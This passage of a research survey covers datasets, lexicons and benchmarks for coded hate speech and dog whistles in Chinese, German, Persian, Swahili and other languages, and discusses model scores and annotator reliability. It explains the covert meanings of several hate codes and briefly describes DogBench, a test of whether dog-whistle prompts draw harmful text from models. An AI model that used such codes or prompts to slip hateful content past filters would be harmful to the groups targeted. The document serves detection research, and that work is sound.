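During this work, annotators added coded terms to a shared document, and experts checked them. The resulting lexicon gives a definition for each of its 830 terms and lists the groups it is usually used against. Its entries have no field for a source or a date, unlike the English glossary's entry for "sex-based rights".

A later study, *Fine-Grained Chinese Hate Speech Understanding* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025), divided the terms into two categories. One contains altered forms, such as sound-alikes, abbreviations, emojis, and characters that users split or merged. The other contains everything else, including "tank", which forum users apply to women with larger bodies and which the researchers call a dog whistle. But this second category also includes slang profanity, whose meaning isn't hidden.

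The first category also involves more than spelling. One racist term merges two characters into a third that is the ordinary word for "silence", so it has an innocent reading as well as an altered form. The researchers don't count the terms with a double meaning, and readers can't work out the number from the two categories.

Two other Chinese sets contain differing amounts of language disguised by changes to its form. For ToxiCloakCN, a 2024 set of 4,582 posts, researchers altered the wording automatically to test whether models would still recognise it as offensive. Bai and colleagues object that such indiscriminate replacements disrupt the context of the original posts. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) reports that sound-alikes make up only 2.5% of the items and toxic emojis 3.2% in ToxiRewriteCN, a set for teaching models to rewrite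 toxic sentences politely.

### Model scores on the Chinese terms

Of the 1,605 test posts in STATE ToxiCN, 502 contain a coded term. Models scored about the same on these posts as on the full test, which suggests that the terms did not make posts much harder for models to label. When models had to produce all four labels with exact wording, DeepSeek-v3 had an F1 of 11.5% on the full test and 11.7% on the posts with coded terms. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the task, scored 23.7% and 22.8%.

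Bai and colleagues suggest two reasons why the coded terms lowered performance so little. Posts that contain them tend to be more openly hateful than the rest, and the term is often the name of the target, which makes the target easier to find. A system can therefore label many of these posts correctly without knowing the term. The English templates for testing Perspective had a similar weakness.

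The later study tested the terms more directly by asking models to list every hateful term in a post. The table gives recall, the share of annotated coded terms that the models found. The looser measure accepts answers that only partly match the annotated wording.

| Model | All terms, exact | All terms, looser | Altered forms, exact | Other coded terms, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 63.8% | 79.3% | 66.1% | 62.0% |
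| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 66.5% | 58.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0% | 57.7% | 39.4% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.7% | 58.2% | 34.4% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 55.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.1% | 41.6% | 27.2% | 34.1% |

Neither category was harder for every model. The overall scores imply that altered forms made up about 43% of the terms in this test, so a single score for "coded terms" would depend heavily on how well a model reads disguised spellings.

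Recall also rewards a model for flagging too much, because false alarms don't lower the score. The researchers chose recall because a definition of coded terms in the prompt would have biased the answers. They report no scores for innocent uses of the same words, such as posts about actual tanks. Kruk and colleagues did test the distinction between coded and innocent uses in English.

In a third test, models explained terms from 100 sampled items, and GPT-4o judged whether each explanation was better than one written by a person. DeepSeek-v3 won 72.6% of its comparisons and Gemini 58.1%, while Llama lost 55.3%. Bai and colleagues have no results for explanations by GPT-4o or Claude because those models' safety features blocked the requests. All four remaining models had more trouble explaining altered forms. For example, DeepSeek's win rate was 63.8% for those and 76.9% for the other terms.

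I would not read these win rates as accuracy, because the judge had found the fewest coded terms of the six models in the recall test. It may have rated fluent explanations above correct ones. In the first study's two case studies, where the researchers compared explanations themselves, DeepSeek-v3 missed the racist meaning of the merged character but correctly explained a reference to Ran Min, an ancient emperor who massacred ethnic minorities and whose name people now use in racist posts.

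Training on the lexicon helped a model catch more offensive language but also produced more false alarms. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the lexicon alone and tested it on COLD, a separate Chinese dataset of offensive language. Its recall rose from 51% to 88%, but its precision fell from 80% to 60%, perhaps because the model had learned to react to words regardless of context. Training on both the lexicon and COLD's own examples gave an F1 of 70.6%, compared with 68.7% for COLD's examples alone.

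Newer models have not done noticeably better at the four-label task. In *SPAR-Hate* (August 2026), a study of prompting methods, DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored an exact F1 of 9.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 8.2% with a few examples in the prompt. Having the models reason from several perspectives raised these scores to 10.8% and 11.6%. The study also reprints older scores, which come from the 502 posts with coded terms, but it isn't clear whether the new scores do too. DeepSeek-v3 had scored between 11% and 12% on either set.

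The 2026 models may understand Chinese codes despite these low scores. Chinese has no spaces between words, and an answer fails the exact measure if it includes one extra character. *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also notes that generative models often miss the exact boundaries. The recall test would be more informative, but its scores in the table are for models from 2025 or earlier.

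Even so, more than 300 teams registered for a 2025 competition on fine-grained Chinese hate speech that used the four-label format, and 100 submitted valid results (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10*).

### Ten languages, without the double meanings

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) covers more languages than any other set here: Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It is adapted from HateCheck, the English suite behind the Perspective templates. It has 36,582 short statements, each either hateful or not, in up to 27 groups per language. Each group tests one ability, such as recognising a threat or telling a quoted insult from a sincere one.

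Native speakers with experience in hate-speech research wrote the statements, using the English ones as a starting point. Almost 89% come from templates with a gap for a group name or a slur. Three annotators reviewed every statement. They disagreed with the intended labels more often than reviewers of the English suite had, and the language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators not following the guidelines. The team kept all the statements and published the individual labels.

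The English suite's closest equivalent to dog-whistle disambiguation was a test for slur homonyms, words that are slurs in one sense and harmless in another. Röttger and colleagues wanted tests that matched across languages, and they removed this one because most of the ten languages had no direct equivalents for the homonyms.

The remaining tests include one for implicit insults and several for altered spellings, three of which were written for Mandarin. The researchers ran the suite on a model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. The model's accuracy in six of the languages shows why results on implicit language need to be compared with results on harmless statements.

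| Language | Implicit insults | Openly dehumanising statements | Positive statements about a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.2% | 92.9% | 47.6% |
| German | 63.4% | 94.3% | 59.0% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 82.9% | 40.0% |
| Mandarin | 52.1% | 97.9% | 75.7% |
| Polish | 55.7% | 87.9% | 73.8% |
| Portuguese | 76.1% | 91.4% | 67.1% |

The model scored best on implicit insults in Hindi, but it also flagged 60% of positive Hindi statements as hateful. It seems to have flagged nearly anything in Hindi that mentioned a protected group. In Mandarin it flagged statements less readily, missing almost half of the implicit insults but catching between 77% and 89% of the altered spellings. A combined score for "disguised hate" would have hidden the difference between those two results. The model is now four years old, so its scores are mainly useful as a guide to reading such results.

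*HateCheckHIn* (2022) extends the same approach to Hindi. It takes 28 tests from the English suite and adds six multilingual ones, on which all the models did very poorly.

### Explaining Persian hate speech

The Persian benchmark is much newer and requires more than a yes-or-no answer. Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Impact*, assembled 1,200 texts from X and Instagram, 300 each of hate speech, dangerous speech, other offensive language and harmless text. A model must choose a category for each text. If the text is harmful, the model must then name the target, the tactic and the moral values the writer appeals to, quote the words that support these answers, describe the underlying harmful story, and rate the text's severity.

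None of the steps covers whether a word has a second meaning. The six tactics are slurs, dehumanisation, stereotypes, incitement, calls for exclusion and conspiracy theories. A dog whistle could appear under several of these tactics, and most obviously in the step on the underlying story, but the labels don't separate it from other implicit hate.

Among the eight models tested, F1 on the first step ranged from 48.0% for one version of Qwen3 to 82.8% for Grok 4.6, with GPT-5.2 at 79.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.2%. Rating severity was harder, and the best F1 after the full sequence of steps was 50.8%, from GPT-5.2. Grok did better when it rated severity directly from the text (58.4%), so the intermediate steps didn't help every model.

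These scores measure agreement with another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labelled all 1,200 texts. Two native Persian speakers independently labelled a sample of 100. On the first step, their kappa was 0.74, and Gemini's labels matched the final human labels with an F1 of 88.8%. That is good agreement for a broad category, but it doesn't show whether Gemini can detect Persian codes. If Gemini labelled a coded post as harmless, a model that labelled it correctly would be marked wrong.

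The researchers also used Gemini to extract keywords from existing labelled data, then found 852 of the texts by searching X for those keywords. A code missing from the keywords could therefore appear in those texts only by chance.

Another doubt is that the similarity measure for free-text descriptions may partly reward models for writing like other models. On a scale of 0 to 100, Grok's descriptions of the underlying story scored 74.5 against Gemini's. The two human annotators' descriptions scored only 58.8 against each other, and the final human versions scored 64.9 against Gemini's. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from the smaller sample.

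### Korean, German and other languages

K-HATERS is a large Korean set. It contains 17,601 online comments in which annotators marked the words that express explicit or implicit hate, according to *AEGIS* (2026), a study that uses it. The labels don't show which of the implicit words also have an innocent meaning, but someone could extract those words and check.

*A novel German TikTok hate speech dataset*, by Fillies, Theisen and colleagues, contains 10,586 comments labelled for far-right extremism and hate speech. The team developed 32 labels with experts on the subject. The dataset covers the same platform and political scene as Zibelnik and Ganslmeier's archive of emoji codes, so it probably contains some of those codes, but a label for far-right extremism would not by itself identify them.

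*MFTCXplain* (2025) combines English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese tweets, many from sets that other researchers had already labelled for hate speech. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) reports that the set has 3,000 tweets, with expert labels for hate speech and moral categories. Like the Persian benchmark, MFTCXplain tests whether a model can explain hate speech, which may or may not include coded language.

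None of these sets includes Japanese or Russian. Test sets with coded terms may well exist in those languages, but they haven't become standard benchmarks in the international literature.

### Matched tests

No test seems to evaluate the same models on matched dog whistles in several languages, so the published scores can't show whether a model understands coded language better in Chinese than in German or Persian. For example, DeepSeek-v3's 63.8% recall on Chinese terms and Gemini's 87% accuracy at detecting English dog whistles come from different tasks with different kinds of items.

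The closest thing to a matched test is *The Multilingual Euphemism Benchmark* (2026), in which Poh, Sammartino and colleagues cover seven languages, including Polish and Ukrainian, and test OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. Its items depend on context, as dog-whistle items should. For example, a system has to decide whether "pull the plug" means ending a patient's life support, cancelling a project or unplugging a device. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Danish and Turkish also have euphemism sets. Most listeners understand a euphemism, though, so good results on these sets wouldn't show that a model understands meanings known only to an in-group.

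Recent safety testing has a similar gap. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) created DogBench to test whether dog whistles in a prompt lead models to write harmful text. They put terms from the English glossary into 50 templates, which produced 11,150 prompts, and did the same with openly offensive terms from HurtLex. Prompts with dog whistles led to harmful answers about four times as often as openly offensive prompts. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because answers to dog-whistle prompts could count as harmful for their implicit meaning alone, while answers to openly offensive prompts had to be explicitly harmful.

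The templates would be easy to translate, but each new language would need its own list of terms. Safety researchers have had little reason to make these lists. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language-model safety from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely used languages other than English received minimal attention.

A matched test would have to pair terms by how they work instead of translating them. The Swedish "suburban gang" and the English "inner city" would make a reasonable pair. "Globalist" would be another candidate, because lists or surveys in both German and Swedish record an antisemitic meaning for it. Each term would also need sentences that use it innocently, so that a model couldn't score well by flagging every use.

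## How much coded language do these resources cover?

Nobody knows how many codes exist worldwide, so the share these lists cover is unknown. The largest list made up mainly of dog whistles is the American glossary of 340 terms. Most of the bigger lists consist largely of open insults.

Kenya has an official list, which covers hostility between groups within the country. The National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), a state body that works on ethnic relations, published it in April 2022, four months before a general election. NCIC's *Hatelex A Lexicon of Hate Speech Terms In Kenya* aimed partly to explore the coded hate terms in common use. *NCIC Declares Hatupangwingwi, Kihii, Mende and 22 Other Words as Hate Speech* (Wanjohi, 2022) reports that the commission's chair described the terms as coded messages. But *mende* is Swahili for "cockroach", an open insult when used about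 a person. An opinion article, The Standard's *Cohesion commission does not have any legal authority to ban words* (2022), points out that the list also includes plain words such as "kill" and "eliminate".

The table compares the Kenyan list with the main resources described so far. The term counts for Hatebase and HurtLex come from *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025), which combined several lists.

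| Resource | Language | Terms | Documented double meaning | Main targets | Words or symbols | Last update | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelsohn and colleagues, glossary | English | 340 | Nearly all | Black people, trans people, Jews | Words, 35 symbols | Total unchanged since 2023 | Public |
| BfV, "Hidden Messages" | German | Not stated | Not counted | Jews | Words, images | May 2026 | Public |
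| TikTok glossary in Worldcrunch | German, English | 27 | Not counted | Mainly migrants and Jews | Mostly emojis | Not stated | Short version public |
| Gothenburg survey | Swedish | 12 tested | Detailed results for 5 | Mainly immigrants | Words | Survey from 2021 | Results in papers |
| NCIC, Hatelex | English, Swahili and four others | 25 | Not counted | Ethnic and political groups | Words | April 2022 | Public |
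| PeaceTech Lab, South Sudan | English and local languages | 38 in 2016, 30 in 2019 | 3 of 10 and 6 of 20 full entries | Ethnic groups | Words | 2019 | Public |
| Uli | Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam, Indian English | Over 600 | Not counted | Women and minorities | Words | Still active in 2026 | Public |
| Maronikolakis and colleagues, HateLexicon | Five languages | 261 | About 25 | Groups in four countries | Words | 2024 | Unclear |
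| STATE ToxiCN lexicon | Chinese | 830 | Not counted | Women, regions, ethnic groups | Words, emojis | 2025 | Open to researchers |
| MOL | Portuguese, five translations | 1,000 | Not counted | Various | Words | First version 2021 | Public |
| HurtLex | Over 50 | 11,008 | Not counted | 17 categories of insult | Words | Greek list revised in 2022 | Public |
| Hatebase | Over 95 | 1,565 | Not counted | Various | Words | Retired in 2022 | Archive only |

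The column on double meanings is mostly empty, and its figures are rough. The South Sudanese figures come from a generous hand count, and the HateLexicon figure is the number of terms that annotators labelled as both neutral and a slur.

A large total can also reflect how the list was compiled. HurtLex started in Italian, but *Cross-lingual Capsule Network for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2021) extracted 6,287 English words from it and only 4,286 Italian ones. Automatic translation may have produced the extra English words, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that English speakers have more insults. The lexicon in *Online antisemitism across platforms* (2021) has over 2,000 entries, but these include combinations such as "filthy" with "Jewish", which are not coded. Hatebase lists "India" as a slur, although *Evolving Hate Speech Online* notes that nearly all uses of the word are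 innocent.

### Which languages, targets and movements are missing?

Hate speech research in general now focuses much less on English. Almost all datasets before 2017 were in English, according to the review *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024). Since 2018, languages outside the five most common have had almost as many new datasets each year as English. Dog-whistle research still covers far fewer languages. Sasse and colleagues' review of detection studies lists two on English and three on Swedish.

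Apart from the broad insult lists, none of the resources in the table covers Japanese, Russian or Burmese. The Burmese gap is especially worrying because hatred of the Rohingya minority spread on Facebook before the genocide of 2017. In the late 2010s, Myanmar had 18 million Facebook users and few Burmese-speaking moderators. netidee's *Hate doesn't only speak English* (2025) describes labelled data for Burmese and Moroccan Arabic as mostly poor or absent. Local organizations may have their own lists.

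Some targets are missing even from the English resources. The American glossary has one misogynistic entry and three anti-Asian ones, and no separate category for hostility based on caste, disability or region. Region matters a good deal in China, where people insult migrants from poorer provinces. *AEGIS* lists region alongside gender and race as a major type of target in STATE ToxiCN. The Kenyan and South Sudanese lists concern ethnic groups that live in the same country and often speak the same languages. An outsider may not know which groups are in conflict or what they call each other.

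The political coverage is also uneven. The American glossary has three entries for liberal speakers, eight for conservatives and seven for people hostile to liberals. The difference may just reflect the glossary's sources, so it doesn't show that liberals use fewer codes. None of the resources in the table was designed to document the codes of Hindu nationalists in India, Buddhist nationalists in Myanmar or Han nationalists in China. They contain only scattered terms, such as "peaceful" as an Indian code for Muslims. The German brochure on the Turkish far right is one of the few publications about a single non-Western movement, and it was written for readers in Germany.

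### Estimating the total from two lists

When Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted GPT-3 for dog whistles, it produced several expressions that might have covert uses but weren't in their glossary, including the names of Muslim political organizations. Such results show that the glossary is incomplete, but they don't measure how much is missing.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, tag and release some fish, then catch a second sample. If many fish in the second sample have tags, the first sample must have included a large share of the population. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) explain this method in *Inferring the size of the causal universe* and apply it to lists of causes and effects that people had written down. They estimated that existing surveys had captured about 6% of some 293,000 causes and effects.

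Suppose (with invented numbers) that one team has a list of 100 codes, another team has a list of 80, and 20 codes are on both. The first list therefore contains 20 of the second team's 80 codes, or a quarter. If it contains a quarter of all codes too, there must be 400 of them. The general formula multiplies the sizes of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

100 × 80 / 20 = 400

Together the lists have 160 different codes, so 240 would still be missing. This figure is rough even if all the assumptions hold. The refined formula that Berenberg and Bagrow used gives about 407, with a standard deviation of 73.

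The method assumes that the two teams worked independently and that every code was equally likely to be found. Copying breaks the first assumption. Suppose the second team, after finding its 80 codes, copies 60 more from the first list. The second list now has 140 codes, 80 of which are also on the first. The formula gives 100 × 140 / 80 = 175, although there are still 400 codes. The teams know 160 codes between them, so they would conclude that they had found 91% of the total when they had found 40%. If the second team copied the whole first list, the estimate would be 160, so the search would look complete.

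Some real lists include terms copied from others. All 298 terms in Silent Signals come from the 340-term glossary, so the formula gives a total of 340, the size of the glossary. In Kenya, CfA (2022), which monitored hate speech during the election campaign, merged the commission's terms into its own list of 169 words and phrases, so comparing those two lists would provide very little information about how many Kenyan codes are missing.

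Teams that don't copy each other may still use the same sources, such as a popular wiki, and a famous code is more likely than an obscure one to appear on both lists. A code known only to a closed group may have no chance of appearing on either. Researchers had the same problem when they estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) reports that a 1998 estimate was only a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages. A later analysis, which accounted for some pages being easier to find than others, put the total about 2.5 times higher.

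Other problems make the estimate too high. If one list has "globalist" and the other has "globalism", a computer may not match them. Missing half of the 20 matches in the example would double the estimate to 800. Codes also change over time, so lists from different dates overlap less, which raises the estimate in the same way. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection across languages, compares the dates of two datasets by dividing the number of years they share by the total number of years they cover. Lists for 2016–2018 and 2018–2020 would score 0.2, which is a good reason not to use the estimation formula on them.

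Lists may also count different things. In *MABPD*, Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) list 449 biased terms from US political and news language, and estimate that the list overlaps by less than 2% with a dog-whistle glossary. If they mean 2% of their own terms, and the glossary is the one with 340 terms, then at most about 9 terms match and the formula gives a total of at least 17,000. This total is not an estimate of the number of American dog whistles, because most terms on the newer list are loaded language with no covert meaning.

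A better estimate of coverage would need two teams that agreed on a definition, searched the same language and period, and didn't see each other's lists. Even then, it would apply only to the kinds of coded language that both teams had some chance of finding.

### Can an English list be translated?

Some coded terms keep their coded meaning in other languages. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) illustrates that "globalist" has both an ordinary use and an antisemitic one in English, and German and Swedish sources also record an antisemitic meaning. The term draws on the old accusation that Jews are disloyal, which antisemites in many countries know. A translator would still have to check which of its meanings local listeners hear.

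A number code works in another country when people there know the phrase it stands for. Neo-Nazis everywhere know "Heil Hitler", so 88 works outside Germany, but 444 only makes sense to someone who knows the German slogan it abbreviates. Puns and altered spellings usually can't be translated. For example, English has no equivalent of a Chinese code that merges two characters into a third.

References to local history can be just as hard to translate. *Giftspritze* ("poison injection") is a German term for Covid-19 vaccination that *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) explains as a more or less implicit reference to Nazi medical experiments. An English speaker would understand the hostility to vaccines but might easily miss the reference. The name of the phone company MTN needs no translation, but it is a code for Dinka people only in South Sudan.

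No published study seems to have translated the English glossary and tested whether native speakers recognized the covert meanings. The nearest attempts, such as the MOL, covered offensive language in general, and about 10% of the MOL's terms had no suitable equivalent. Dog whistles are probably harder to translate than insults, because the translation needs both an innocent meaning and an in-group that knows the covert one. *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (2021) gives the example of *inútil* ("useless"), which is an insult when applied to a person but an ordinary complaint about a smartphone. The word translates easily because both uses rely on the same open meaning.

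Specialized lists help translators with slang. *Cross-lingual hate speech detection based on multilingual domain-specific word embeddings* (2021) used HurtLex to match hateful words between languages because the lexicon has colloquial equivalents that general dictionaries usually leave out.

Training a detector in one language and using it in another avoids translating a list. However, *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a review of this research, reports that detection of implicit language is much harder to transfer than detection of open abuse when the target language has little data. Transfer tends to work better between related languages, such as English and German, than between English and Swahili or Chinese.

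Even people in the same city may direct their hatred at different groups depending on the language they use. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (Ferrara, 2026) compared online hate in English, Chinese and Malay in Singapore, using language models to label the comments. The association between language and target was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no association, compared with 0.08 for the moral values that writers appealed to and 0.07 for emotions. This gives some support to Decoding Antisemitism's approach of organizing a guide by ideas, which may carry across languages more easily than words and targets.

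Another option is to build each list from sources in its own language. *Explain the Flag* (2026) did this for English, French and Greek by collecting terms that each language's Wiktionary marked as derogatory or insulting. The Greek list was short enough for native speakers to review in full. The English and French lists were too long for that, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 filtered them and people evaluated its performance. This approach avoids mistranslation, but it misses any meaning that volunteers haven't added to the dictionary.

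### HateDay: a random sample of one day's tweets

A list can cover many terms and still be a poor guide to what people post. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at the wider problem of hate speech by testing detectors on ordinary tweets. They drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets each from all tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Eight samples covered one language each (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and four covered one country each (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used.

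On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers then compared detectors' average precision on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, the suite of short test statements. Average precision summarizes how precise a model is at different levels of recall. A model that ranked tweets at random would score about the same as the share of hateful tweets. The table gives the results for the model that did best on HateDay in each language.

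| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | Not covered | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | Not covered | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The academic tests overstated performance in every language, though hardly at all in French. HateDay scores average 23.1% for the five European languages and 9.3% for the other three, but the drop from the academic scores doesn't follow the same division. English fell far more than Arabic, which already scored low on the academic datasets. Some of the drop was to be expected, because average precision tends to fall when hateful posts are rarer.

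Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors often confused hate with other offensive language, and that academic datasets concentrated on the wrong targets. Political groups, for example, were the target of up to 66% of the hate in the German sample, but most academic datasets gave them much less attention. Detectors did better when the targets in academic datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples), while the amount of labelled data had no significant effect. If the same is true of code lists, covering the groups that people attack in a particular country will help more than adding terms about familiar targets.

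The results are a good reason to expect scores on coded language to drop in real use too, because sets such as Silent Signals also contain an artificially high proportion of the language they test for.

HateDay doesn't measure how large that drop would be, because it has no separate label for coded speech. Its definition of hate requires a direct attack, abuse, a threat or the promotion of violence, so annotators may well have labelled some dog whistles as neutral, and a detector that correctly flagged one of those would lose points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two general-purpose language models were small. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so its score is very uncertain. The researchers chose languages that already had a dataset in a public catalogue, which excluded Japanese, the language of about a fifth of that day's original tweets.

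Testing for dog whistles with a random sample would require a lot of labelling. If coded posts were a tenth as common as the hateful tweets in HateDay, a sample of 20,000 posts would contain about 14 of them. Finding 500 would mean labelling more than 700,000 posts, and the annotators would have to recognize the codes.

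## Who can label coded language reliably?

Most people who label coded language don't belong to the groups that use it. Mendelsohn and colleagues belonged to almost none of the in-groups in their glossary, and the workers and students who label test sets are usually outsiders too. Researchers who want better labels look for "insiders", but an insider can be someone who uses the code, a member of the group it targets, or a local expert who knows the language and its politics. These three kinds of insider know different things, and even insiders of the same kind often disagree.

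### How much do outsiders recognise?

Kruk and colleagues recruited 62 crowdworkers for their 100-sentence English test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Across 720 answers, the workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 66.8% of the time, but chose the right meaning from seven options only 47.3% of the time.

The second figure is worse than it looks because half of the sentences contained no dog whistle, and the researchers seem to have counted a correct "no" as a right answer on every task. If so, a worker who always answered "no" would have scored 50%. Accuracy and F1 can be used together to estimate how many sentences of each kind the workers labeled correctly.

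| Task | Accuracy | F1 | Coded sentences right, out of 50 | Harmless sentences flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a dog whistle | 66.8% | 64.8% | 31 | 14 |
| Identify the words | 49.0% | 33.6% | 13 | 14 |
| Choose the meaning | 47.3% | 29.7% | 11 | 14 |

The last two columns are estimates, but the number of false alarms is the same for all three tasks, as it should be if the scoring assumption is right. By this estimate, the workers understood only about 11 of the 50 dog whistles. The same calculation gives about 37 for the best model, Gemini with a few worked examples, a wider gap than in the accuracy scores.

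The researchers had vetted the workers by checking their answers on harmless sentences, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole result. They did not test experts, and they had too few answers to tell whether workers from particular communities did better.

Labellers of non-English data usually speak the language, but speaking it doesn't make them experts on its coded language. For *Cracking the Code* (2025), four students of computer science and statistics sorted 200 Chinese posts from ToxiCN by type of code. They could answer "None" but were urged to choose a type whenever possible, which probably made the posts look more coded than they were. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six crowd workers living in Germany, two of them non-native speakers, to label German TikTok comments about immigrants. The study also warns that labellers' political leanings may affect how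 they interpret anti-immigrant comments.

### Why agreement isn't proof

The two researchers who labelled the Silent Signals test sentences kept only those they agreed on, so agreement on the finished set would be perfect even if some of the labels were wrong.

The filter removed fewer than five items, so a bigger problem is that the two researchers worked on the same project and used the same glossary. They could easily make the same mistake. For example, the glossary gives "terrorist" only an Islamophobic meaning. Two people who relied on that entry might agree that a post calling liberals terrorists was not coded, and their agreement would not reveal the missing meaning. A better check would be to ask someone who had not read the glossary and knew the term from another source.

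Readers often can't tell whether a dataset had such a check. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 78 gave no demographic information about the people who labelled them. When labellers disagreed, 48 datasets used the majority label and another nine left out the disputed items, which can remove the ambiguous cases that a system will meet in real use.

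### What each kind of insider knows

The three kinds of insider know different things about the South Sudanese code "MTN". Only the person using it knows for certain whether they meant Dinka people or the phone company. But that person may not know where the code came from or how frightening it sounds to a Dinka traveller. Some people repeat a dog whistle without recognising its covert meaning, so even users can be wrong about what a phrase conveys.

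People who use coded language have little reason to help researchers, because explaining a code to outsiders makes it less useful for secret communication. Mendelsohn and colleagues would have liked in-group members to check their glossary, but the researchers had a hostile relationship with many of these communities, including white supremacists. Anyone who did agree to help could give false answers that the researchers would have trouble detecting.

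A Dinka traveller may know from experience that "MTN" can be a threat. Members of a targeted group may also recognise when outsiders have taken over the group's vocabulary. The English glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person that antisemites use as a signal to each other, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. Someone who grew up with these words is less likely to mistake ordinary use for hatred. However, targeted people don't automatically have access to closed forums, and a new code may be as obscure to them as to everyone else.

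A local expert, such as a South Sudanese journalist, can connect "MTN" with disputes over land and compare how different communities use it. This is probably the most useful knowledge for writing a lexicon entry. But the journalist may never have faced the threat personally and may belong to a community involved in the disputes.

One person can be more than one kind of insider. Some research also uses "ingroup" to mean the people under attack, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in work on dog whistles.

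### Do members of a targeted group agree?

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) looks at the "ingroup" in this other sense, comparing how members of eight targeted groups and other people rated the same posts. In the study, 828 participants in the United States rated 6,822 English posts, many with an invented conversation around them. Each post received six ratings, three from members of the group it mentioned and three from other people.

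Outsiders and members of the targeted group disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where group members saw none in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but more often missed harm that group members saw in posts about Asian people. Recruiting annotators from the targeted group can therefore reduce the number of posts labeled harmful.

Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the members' ratings as correct, but this is harder when members disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (not the similarly titled study of extremist forums), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women about slurs that some members of their communities have reclaimed. Participants labelled 100 posts for each of three slurs, judging how the writer was using the word, whom it targeted and whether they would report the post. Agreement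 was close to chance, with alpha values of 0.15, 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs.

Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers deliberately gave them no training, so clearer instructions might have raised agreement. The participants also had no information about who wrote the posts, and a slur can be hostile or friendly depending on who uses it. Still, the result suggests that researchers should not rely on one member of a community to supply the correct label on behalf of everyone else.

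Every post in the slur study contained an openly offensive word. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) used 30 invented posts that were closer to dog whistles. They sounded like ordinary opinions about immigration, religion and gender but borrowed arguments from groups hostile to minorities. The 104 participants were all in the United States or Canada, and half had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. These participants found the posts more relevant to their own lives, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other participants.

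Seven of the 52 people in the comparison group also had direct experience of the topic, which could have hidden a small difference between the groups. Even so, a demographic questionnaire seems a poor way to find people who will recognise coded hostility.

### Local experts in four countries

*Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) gave local people much more control. Its dataset, XtremeSpeech, contains 20,297 passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. The researchers asked 13 independent fact-checkers to collect hostile passages they came across in their work, rather than finding passages by keyword search. The Brazilians drew on WhatsApp groups, for example, and the Germans on Telegram and public social networks. The fact-checkers also helped design the labels.

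The fact-checkers were local experts who did not necessarily belong to the groups under attack, although the paper's title refers to affected communities. The researchers chose them because their work puts them in regular contact with both the targets of hostile speech and the people who spread it. The number from each country matches the number in the later HateLexicon project, so many of the same people may have worked on both.

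One Kenyan post reads, "such horrible things can only be found in Luo Nyanza". Nyanza is a province, and the Luo are one of Kenya's ethnic groups. The post blames the Luo for something terrible and may imply that they deserve retaliation. A keyword search for insults would miss it, and a foreign labeller might mistake it for a comment about local crime.

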